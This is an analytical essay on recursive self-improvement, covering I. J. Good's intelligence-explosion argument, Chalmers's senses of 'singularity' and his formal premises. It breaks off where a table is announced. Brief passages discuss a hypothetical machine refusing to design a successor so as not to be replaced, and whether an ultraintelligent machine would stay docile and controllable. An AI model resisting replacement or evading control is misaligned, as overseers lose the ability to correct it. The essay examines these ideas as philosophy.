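# Recursive self-improvement: I. J. Good's mechanism and the moderate and strict senses of "singularity"

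## The meanings of "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement"

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI systems and so become better at making the next improvement. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would also surpass people at that. It could design a better machine than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

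Many people call the intelligence explosion the "singularity". Both that word and "recursive self-improvement" have several meanings, so two people who disagree about whether either will happen may have different events in mind.

### Three senses of "singularity"

In *The Singularity*, an analysis of Good's idea, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any period of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, whether or not machines design other machines. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers considers central, it is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent generation.

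The moderate sense of "singularity" does not require a speed explosion, in which faster computers shorten the time needed to design still faster ones. Chalmers treats intelligence and speed explosions as logically independent. If every new machine took a year to design and each was more intelligent than the last, intelligence would rise without the design cycle getting any shorter. Conversely, a machine of fixed ability could run on faster and faster chips, producing a speed explosion with no gain in intelligence.

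The moderate sense doesn't require infinite growth either. Chalmers grants that the known laws of physics rule out endless growth, but says human brains are probably far below the physical limit. A process that made machines far more intelligent than people and then stopped for good would still be a singularity in the moderate sense. The strict sense requires generations of machines to arrive so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

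How far is "a long way"? Chalmers defines three levels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Nobody can measure the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a physicist, but the comparison shows that "superintelligence" means much more than "a very good scientist". Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses everyone at everything, would be well above the threshold for AI+. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that any system can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, though he later tries to do without this assumption. He also judges intelligence by behaviour, so a system can reach AI++ whether or not it is conscious.

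In Chalmers's scheme, the bare term "AI" means human-level AI, although everyday speech applies it to any chatbot or chess program. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate things, so speed alone does not lift a system from one level to the next. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, illustrates this difference in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the paper that brought the word "singularity" into wide circulation. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He calls a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity".

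In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his 2010 paper, Chalmers defines the moderate sense of "singularity" as a rapid rise in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn. He uses "rapid" loosely. In the 2010 paper, he suggested that the step from AI+ to AI++ might take years, but he was willing to stipulate decades.

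### Who does the work

Chalmers grades singularities mainly by their outcome, while people grade recursive self-improvement by how much of the work of building AI the machines do.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes two versions of recursive self-improvement in his newsletter, *Import AI 460* (2026). In his "prosaic" version, AI helps researchers make better AI, which then helps them more, so the productivity gains of AI laboratories compound. In his "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. Plainer names are partial recursion for the first and full recursion for the second, in which AI both designs and builds its successor without human work. Clark claims only that the prosaic version has begun at Anthropic, and he calls his evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

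The maximalist wording describes an ability that a laboratory might not use. A month earlier, in *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) used the phrase "no-human-involved AI R&D" to mean a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor. A laboratory could have such a system and still keep all its researchers at work, so that it was capable of full recursion but practised only the partial kind.

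Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for both versions. In May 2026 Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, used it for AI that helps speed up AI research, which is partial recursion. In June Marina Favaro and Clark, in Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself*, reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and wrote that "we are not there yet". In the newsletter introducing that essay, Clark wrote that preliminary forms of recursive self-improvement had started. The two statements are consistent because they use different thresholds.

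There are also many possible stages between the two versions. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, 2026), which catalogues what writers have meant by such terms, includes three milestones from Ajeya Cotra. A sector of the economy reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely keep it producing without humans. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. In AI research, full recursion becomes possible at adequacy, when removing the humans would still slow the work, so full recursion need not be fast.

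That is one reason to treat outcome and division of labour as independent scales. There are also cases in which people stay involved and the outcome is still extreme. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arrive through "intelligence amplification", in which teams of people and computers together outdo any human alone, and that this would be easier to achieve than pure AI. In David Roodman's 2020 growth model, which appears in Cunningham's catalogue, projected gross world product goes to infinity in finite time. The table gives an example of each combination, and most of the examples are hypothetical.

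| Outcome | Partial recursion: people still do part of the work | Full recursion: AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose sense: fast, unpredictable change | The laboratories in Clark's prosaic version keep speeding up, and technology changes faster than anyone can foresee | Each model builds the next, but the gains dwindle near human level; cheap copies still upend the economy |
| Moderate sense: an intelligence explosion | Vinge's teams of people and computers keep designing better computers for themselves, until the teams are superintelligent | Good's ultraintelligent machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one, up to some physical limit |
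| Strict sense: infinity | On paper only: researchers with AI tools drive output along a curve like Roodman's, which reaches infinity at a finite date | On paper only: each machine in a thought experiment by Chalmers builds one twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, without end |

Two cells on the left fit only on a generous reading. The moderate sense names a mechanism as well as an outcome, and in Good's version of the mechanism a machine does the designing. If people supply part of the design, it is the team that grows more intelligent. Vinge was willing to call that a singularity, though someone who follows Good strictly might not be. In the cell below it, economic output goes to infinity, whereas the strict sense concerns speed and intelligence. The people who wrote down the mathematics for the bottom row do not take it literally. Chalmers points to the limits of physics, and Roodman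 expects that an explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

### What "self" covers

The "self" in "self-improvement" can be a single program that changes itself, which is the older idea. *Seed AI*, an entry on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, starting from minimal intelligence and working up to the human level or beyond.

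The "self" can also be a line of systems, each of which builds the next. Clark gives an example, quoted by Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), in which each new version of Claude could be built by the previous one. No individual system improves itself in this case. Good's passage also fits this picture, since his machine designs other machines. In Clark's prosaic version, the "self" is broader still and includes a whole laboratory and its staff.

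A successor is the system that an AI system designs or helps to design, whether that is a new model or a changed version of itself. This definition is deliberately broad, which does little harm because Good's mechanism depends on the next designer being better at design, whether or not it is the same individual as the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI", makes a similar point about the parts of a single system in a mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006). His correspondent had suggested that an intelligent system might have a simple, fixed top layer. Yudkowsky answered that it hardly matters to Good's idea which layers do the improving or which layers improve. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and divides them more finely.

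Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers describe it by its speed (days, years, decades) and by its shape, which might be one jump inside a small group or a long acceleration across the economy. The best-known test comes from Paul Christiano in 2018, and Cunningham reproduces it. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and otherwise it is fast. In 2008, Robin Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff involves output doubling almost four times as fast. His test also measures output, not intelligence, so machines could become far more capable some time before economic statistics show it.

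### Where the words came from

Good's 1965 passage contains "intelligence explosion" but not "singularity", a term from mathematics that had entered the discussion a little earlier. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam used it in the loose sense when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history.

Vinge established "singularity" as a term. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest citation is his opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, where he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a place that understanding cannot reach. He based the comparison on this impenetrability, not on infinity,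 the feature that gives the strict sense its name.

By 1993 Vinge was distinguishing his view from that of von Neumann, who he thought had meant normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway. Others continued to use the word loosely. The dictionary cites M. Stiegler, who in 1989 described a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms us.

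Ray Kurzweil's popular 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, spread the term further. In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted the term's users into three schools, which Chalmers cites: "accelerating change" for Kurzweil, "event horizon" for Vinge, and "intelligence explosion" for Good. These schools only partly match the three senses. No one on Yudkowsky's list represents the strict sense, and Vinge fits partly under the loose sense and partly under the moderate one, because he was concerned both with superhuman minds and with how they would make the future unpredictable.

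The term "recursive self-improvement" came from the idea of seed AI. Cunningham lists it under Yudkowsky's paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which was published in 2007 but which Yudkowsky says he wrote in 2002. The paper defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then connected the term to Good's "intelligence explosion". Bostrom wrote that an early AI could design an improved version of itself, and that such a process "might continue long enough to result in an intelligence explosion". That sentence treats recursive self-improvement as a cause and the explosion as one possible effect, a useful distinction that much later writing doesn't make.

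Cunningham's catalogue covers 28 publications, from Good to Clark's June newsletter, and charts which terms later writers adopted from earlier ones. Most terms, such as Holden Karnofsky's "PASTA" for AI that automates the work behind scientific and technological advance, were used only by the person who coined them. Only a handful came into common use: "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth", and a recent cluster of terms around the "software intelligence explosion", a runaway that comes from better software alone.

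Even the shared terms change meaning from one paper to another. One of them is ASARA, an acronym for AI systems that automate AI research and development. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied it to systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden required enough AI to replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The meaning of "singularity" has changed the most. The economist William Nordhaus defined it in 2021 as the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year, whereas no finite growth rate is enough for a singularity in the strict sense.

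## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good developed his 1965 argument in stages. He had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and by 1965 he had been writing about intelligent machines for more than a decade. He gives his reasoning in only three sentences of the famous paragraph, so his earlier texts are the best guide to his assumptions.

### The earlier versions

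*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is based on a lecture Good gave at IBM the previous December. Most of it concerns the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that would learn to tell shapes apart. Near the end, Good argues that once people had designed a machine that was "good enough", perhaps for $100 million, they could use it to design an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

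Good doesn't explain what "good enough" means. The natural reading is "good enough to design a better machine", which makes the first step true but leaves open how intelligent the machine has to be.

Good also had a separate reason to expect a sudden change. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. This argument doesn't depend on machines designing machines. It is hard to reconcile with his view three years later, when he accepted that machines with only "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory might be "fantastically useful".

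That later view comes from Good's short 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes how people might build the machine that starts the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms took up only about a million of them. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than one with that of an ordinary baby. Once people had educated this machine and explained to it how it was built, they could ask it to design a bigger and much cheaper one.

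The result in Good's 1962 essay is an "explosive development in science", and he defines "explosive" in a footnote as far faster than any science has developed before. He does not suggest that anything becomes infinite.

Good published the final version of his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of this long paper is about how brains store memories and meanings. The argument for an explosion comes early, in a section on what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth.

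### The 1965 argument in steps

With its unstated assumptions filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at designing machines.
4. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
5. That machine designs better than the people who designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself.
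6. The better machine can design a better one still, and so on for many generations.
7. So there is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, so nobody can dispute it. Good states the second explicitly, and the third follows from the first two. Elsewhere in the paper, he defends the claim that people can build such a machine. He never states the sixth step, but goes directly from "even better machines" to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow.

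Good's argument counts machine design as an intellectual activity, but designing a machine that works usually takes more than thought. Good expected people to find the right design by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. He warned that experiments on his theory of neural networks would be laborious and expensive. In a note to the 1962 essay, he also passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on artificial neural networks can mislead when the networks have too few components. If Fairthorne was right, a designer can't always test an idea on a small network, and even a brilliant machine would sometimes have to build large ones and wait for the results.

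This doesn't refute the argument, since a better thinker would presumably choose better experiments and learn more from each. But an advantage in thinking doesn't give a machine an equal advantage in the whole job of producing a better one.

### Building the first machine

B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but replied that if people could build one, it was "fairly probable" that they could get an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He thought Bowden should have considered everything that would follow once machines could design machines, rather than comparing the machine with one more human being.

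The 1965 paper gives no calculation for "double the cost". The likely support is the 1962 comparison of the baby with the baby Newton, in which a small change to a brain produces a large change in what it can achieve. That is a reasonable point about the range of human ability, but much weaker evidence about machines far beyond Newton, because nobody has seen such a machine or knows what it would take to build one.

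Good also suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much as the economist J. M. Keynes, whom another writer had estimated to be worth at least £100 billion to the world. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On those figures, the project would break even if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of success. However, Good also said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, since it might make the human race redundant. If an enormous loss is about as likely as an enormous benefit, a tiny chance of the benefit no longer justifies the expense.

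Good expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network with a very large number of parts operating at once, and he suggested linking the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters. The machine would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. It would need to be very good at using ordinary language so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. Good thought a network might learn the meanings of words through such training without its builders first solving every problem of semantics. The radio links have not come into use, but today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that learn language from examples and partly from reinforcement.

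Good's preferred approach, building a machine that learns, makes the first machine easier to build but may make the second one harder. Good pointed out in 1959 that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. If this worked, they could teach the machine how it was built but not why that design produces intelligence. The machine would have to work that out itself before it could improve the design by anything better than trial and error.

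Good's forecasts were too early. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades.

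These failures concern the date of the first machine. They do not disprove Good's central claim, which is about what would happen if such a machine existed. But they do count against his judgement of how hard it is to build intelligence, including his estimate of "double the cost".

### One machine against the community that built it

Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, "any man however clever". But no single person would build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good wrote that it would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". The machine could far surpass each of these people and still be a worse designer than all of them working together.

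Suppose 1,000 engineers take ten years to build the first machine, and it can do the work of 50 of them. It far surpasses any individual engineer, but it would need 200 years to do a project of the same size alone, assuming the work divides evenly. The people it competes with will also have computers. Good expected that until ultraintelligence arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machines supplying speed and accuracy and the people supplying imagination.

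The simplest way to close this gap is to build more machines, since 20 copies would match the original team. In 1962 Good proposed linking machines so that they could act as one. He thought they would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate by speech, which is slow. He added that if the links were tight enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

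Speed could also let a single being outperform a whole community. Chalmers imagines one that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons, and a mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would get through five years of thinking in under three minutes. But fast components do not guarantee a fast mind. Good stressed that the brain does far more at once than any computer of his day, so he thought the machine would probably need many parts working in parallel.

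The machine could also join the engineers. It could start from the finished design rather than repeat ten years of work, and the team should be better with the machine than without it. This is probably the most realistic way to get a second machine, but it is only partial recursion, so progress still depends on people as well as on the machine.

Redefining an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses the entire community of engineers would avoid the difficulty. Such a machine could certainly design something better than they could, given the same resources. But it would also be much harder to build, and "double the cost" would be harder to believe. Good's reply to Bowden was about surpassing an ordinary person, not a profession.

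### From one better machine to many

If the first machine, A, is a better designer than everyone who worked on it, it can design a better machine, B. Good gives no reason in his paragraph to expect a third machine.

The argument has a gap because the definition of "ultraintelligent" compares machines only with people, not with other machines. Suppose people can design an ultraintelligent machine, A. Since A designs better than people, it can design a better machine, B. If B is also ultraintelligent, it too can design something better than people can, but a copy of B would meet that standard. The definition doesn't imply that B can design a machine better than itself. The argument therefore needs the further premise that a machine that designs better than its predecessor can produce a successor that designs better still.

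This can fail if B is better than A only at something other than design. If A's owners ask for a machine that is better at medicine, they might get a superb doctor that is no better than A at designing machines. In the 1962 essay, the owners ask for "a far more economical and larger machine", but lower cost and greater size are not the same as greater skill at design. They may help, because cheaper machines allow more copies and larger ones may think better, but Good would have to show how much.

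In 1959, Good distinguished between making improvements and getting better at making them. He defined learning as what an organisation does when it changes how it pursues an aim and the changes tend to be improvements. He called the method of making these changes a "procedure of type II". The organisation can improve this method too, then the method it uses to do that, and so on. An intelligence explosion needs this higher kind of improvement, because each machine has to be better at making improvements, not just better at other tasks. Good used the idea to speculate about the layers of the brain's cortex and did not connect it with an intelligence explosion.

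The gains also must not shrink too quickly. If B is 10 points more intelligent than A and each later gain is half the size of the one before, the machines never get more than 20 points beyond A. In 1962 Good discussed another obstacle, a possible ceiling on machine intelligence below the level of gifted people, but he thought this unlikely. He considered that people might not be much more intelligent than they are because a brain with too many neurons would have insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. But he preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head might make a person top-heavy or that smaller neurons might be too noisy.

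Those explanations favour Good's case because the limits they describe, such as the neck's ability to support a larger head, would not apply to a machine. They make it plausible that intelligence could exceed the human level, but they don't establish by how much, or how quickly each generation of machines could improve on the last. An editor's note to the same essay adds that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very intelligent machine would take a long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the point would apply equally to designing better minds.

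Finally, for an explosion to happen, a machine that can design a successor must actually design one. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could improve itself instead, by gradually acquiring new equipment until it had changed "out of all recognition". This would satisfy a machine that objected only to being replaced, but one that wanted to stay as it was would object to self-improvement too. Adding equipment also differs from designing a new machine, so this route leads to an explosion only if the extra equipment makes the machine better at planning the next addition.

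### The last invention and the docile machine

Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people ever need to make, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Docility is a condition for people being able to stop inventing, not for the explosion, which could happen without it.

This condition is odd because the machine itself is supposed to tell people how to control it. People could rely on its instructions only if it was already honest and willing to help, so the builders would need to have solved part of the control problem before they switched it on. A docile first machine would also not be enough. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess, so both docility and skill at design would have to pass from each machine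 to its successor. He gives no reason in his paragraph to expect that either would.

Good took the danger seriously throughout. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wanted a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would hold a summit conference and decide to join together. By 1970 he was proposing an association to deal with the dangers. Yet he opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued such a machine mainly because he thought it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

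### The superteacher

A parody makes it easier to see which premise Good's argument depends on. Chalmers heard it from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers. By the parody's reasoning, a "teaching explosion" is then bound to follow and leave present-day education far behind.

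Hardly anyone would accept this argument about teaching, although it has the same form as Good's. So the form alone doesn't establish an explosion, and at least one of the assumptions Good needs must be doubtful for teaching.

Chalmers questions whether we can train a superteacher, since no simple extension of ordinary teacher training seems likely to produce one. He also questions whether a teacher's advantage passes to the pupils in full. If one teacher is 10 percent better than another, the first teacher's pupils will not necessarily be 10 percent better at teaching than the second's. The gains may also shrink as teachers approach the limits of the human brain.

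The first doubt matters less than the second. Suppose that a superteacher, better than every other teacher alive, appears tomorrow. Most people would expect her to train some excellent teachers, a few of whom might even be better than she is. They would not expect those teachers to train better ones still, and so on until education had changed beyond recognition. Granting that the first superteacher exists does almost nothing to make the explosion believable. The argument still needs a reason to think that each generation of teachers would train a better one.

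Defenders of Good can point out that a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, whereas a designer of machines can give the next machine more parts, faster parts or a different arrangement of parts. Machine designers can therefore try to move the limit that stops the teaching explosion. If machines turned out to have a ceiling, Good placed his main hope of an explosion in specially bred men and women of exceptional genius, who might find a way to remove that ceiling. Unlike teaching, breeding can change the brain a person starts with, but each generation takes decades to grow up.

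This difference explains how machine design could avoid the limits of teaching, but it doesn't guarantee that outcome. A designer who is free to change everything about the next machine may still turn a 10 percent advantage in design skill into a successor only 1 percent more skilled. To rule that out, Good needed something like the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Chalmers made it an explicit premise of his own argument, and he suspects that the prospects for a full singularity depend largely on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on it.

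## Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

Good put his argument into a single paragraph, so it is hard to say exactly what a sceptic has to deny. Chalmers rewrote it with explicit premises to make this clear. His version climbs through his three levels, from AI (human-level) to AI+ (beyond any human) to AI++ (superintelligence):

1. Absent defeaters, AI will arrive before long.
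2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers calls these premises equivalence (machines will equal people), extension (they will then surpass people) and amplification (they will then leave people far behind). Only amplification uses Good's idea of machines designing better machines. A defeater is anything, such as a war or a decision to stop, that keeps a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems.

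### Centuries and decades

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" covers the three stages combined, which he rounds to "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so.

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He distrusted forecasts based on the steady improvement of hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Vinge had expected greater-than-human intelligence much sooner, between 2005 and 2030, and in 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021.

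With such generous limits, the argument supports only a moderate claim. It doesn't require each stage to be shorter than the last or anything to become infinite. Someone who thinks human-level AI is 80 years away and AI+ would take another 30 can accept every premise.

The limits may be too generous for the conclusion to be interesting. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Chalmers's paper, thought the conclusion too weak to be significant because human intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect), and cultural development adds to what people can do together. Given enough time, these trends alone would lead to AI++.

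Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limits. At three points per decade, people would gain 90 IQ points in 300 years, which would take them to AI+ at best. Culture may be a stronger force, but by Hanson's own account it took about 100,000 years to raise the intelligence of human communities by the gap between a mouse and a person. So "soon after" is essential to the claim. If it could mean 100,000 years, the amplification premise might be true even if no machine ever designed another.

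### Reaching the human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, and that such a simulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

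Some philosophers, such as J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, argue that human thought goes beyond computation, so a computer couldn't do everything a brain does. Chalmers disagrees, and he points out that the premise doesn't require AI to be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on some unusual physical process, engineers might learn to use that process too. But he can't fully dismiss the objection that something nonphysical affects the brain and that nobody could reproduce it, though he sees little evidence for this.

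Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem for the evolutionary argument. Creatures can ask how intelligence evolved only on planets where it evolved. Even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks will live on such a planet, so the fact that it happened here may be weak evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In his reply, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

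### Extendible methods

The case for the extension premise depends on whether the method that first produces AI will be "extendible", Chalmers's term for a method that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If it is, then by definition people can soon extend it and get AI+.

Biological reproduction, the standard way of creating human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers remarks that having better sex doesn't mean our babies will be geniuses. Genetic engineering might change this, but it would be a new method.

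Brain emulation has a similar drawback. The first emulations might be crude, and better ones would come closer to the original brain. But once an emulation behaves just like that brain, making it more accurate will not make it more intelligent. This creates a tension in Chalmers's argument, because the method he relies on most to show that AI is possible does not by itself lead beyond human-level AI.

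Chalmers answers that brain emulation could still help people find an extendible method, even if it isn't one itself. They could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups and put them to work on AI. They could also alter the emulations or use them to learn how intelligence works. The extension premise therefore requires only that the method behind the first AI is extendible or soon leads to one that is.

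Machine learning looks more promising. Researchers start with a simple system and a learning algorithm, then let the system learn from data or its surroundings. If this produced AI, they could probably improve the algorithm or let the system learn for longer. Chalmers says much the same about artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the best survive, and about programs people write by hand, since almost every program so far has had room for improvement.

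Even so, a method that has worked up to the human level may not work above it. If a system learns purely by imitating people, further training might only make it a better imitator, which is the same problem that emulation has. A system that learns from the results of its own actions doesn't have this limit. The method would also have to extend across the upper half of the range of human ability, because AI need only match an average person, whereas AI+ must surpass the most intelligent person alive. If Good was right about the baby and the baby Newton, this range is small in engineering terms.

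The AI researcher Drew McDermott was more sceptical. Awret (2012) reports in *Introduction*, a guide to the commentaries, that McDermott argued against the extendibility of handwritten programs, machine learning and artificial evolution. He also doubted that hardware would keep improving smoothly, because breakthroughs in its design are unpredictable.

In a separate report, McDermott (2012, *Theorem (informal statement)*) claimed that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. Most computer scientists reject P = NP, the conjecture that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. But McDermott's formal definition of an extendible method requires each improved program to quickly solve every solvable problem of a given size in a class for which nobody knows a quick general method. People can't do that either, so a program could far surpass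 them without meeting this requirement.

People might also already be as intelligent as anything can be, or the human ability to create intelligence might run out exactly at the human level. Chalmers admits that he can't rule this out but finds it implausible, since there is no reason to expect evolution to have stopped at the highest possible intelligence.

Finally, human enhancement might lead to AI+ without first producing AI. People might use drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants to make themselves more intelligent, and the enhanced people might then find better enhancements. Chalmers measures AI+ against present-day humans and counts a brain with artificial implants as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person with such implants would qualify. He expects this route to be only a first stage, because biological tissue limits how fast a brain can work and perhaps how well it can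 think.

### The step from AI+ to AI++

Chalmers defends the amplification premise by mathematical induction, which proves that something holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first and that, whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Here the numbers stand for generations of machines.

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, which may be human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta). Chalmers calls one system "significantly more intelligent" than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument is then:

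1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above zero, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

The claim that there is an AI₁ is true by definition. Almost all the difficulty lies in the claim that each machine will be followed by a significantly better one.

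Suppose, for illustration, that the designers of AI₁ score 100 for intelligence and AI₁ scores 110, so δ is 10. The designers can design a machine that scores at least 110, since they designed AI₁. If a 10-point lead in intelligence also brings a 10-point lead in the best machine one can design, then AI₁ can design a machine, AI₂, that scores at least 120. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can design one that scores at least 130.

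This example depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

Let I(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and D(x) the intelligence of the best system x can design.

- AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, so D(AIₙ₋₁) ≥ I(AIₙ).
- AIₙ is ahead of AIₙ₋₁ by at least δ, so by the proportionality thesis D(AIₙ) ≥ D(AIₙ₋₁) + δ.
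- Together, these give D(AIₙ) ≥ I(AIₙ) + δ.

So AIₙ can design a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, and it will if there are no defeaters. The induction uses the proportionality thesis once per generation, to infer that a more intelligent machine is also a better designer.

It would not be enough to assume only that a more intelligent designer can always design a somewhat more intelligent machine. The series of machines would then never end, but if each gain in intelligence were half the one before, no machine would reach 120.

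Chalmers states the proportionality thesis in two ways that have different consequences. In his reply, he says an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems one can design. If δ is a fixed 10 points, as in the example, getting from 100 to 10,000 takes 990 generations. In the original paper, he also allows δ to be a ratio. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the same hundredfold increase takes only 49 generations. But if the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting level.

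The number of generations also affects the timing. The induction shows at most that AI++ will come, not that it will come within decades. At one generation a year, 49 generations would take about half a century, and 990 would take almost a millennium. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so that later steps will take much less time than the step from humans to AI+. His claim about timing therefore depends on faster hardware, although an intelligence explosion doesn't by definition require a speed explosion.

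Chalmers says little to support the proportionality thesis itself. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers supports it only by comparing what Alan Turing could design with what an average person could.

### Choosing a measure of intelligence

Whether gains shrink can depend on how one measures intelligence. The table gives the same four machines two different scores.

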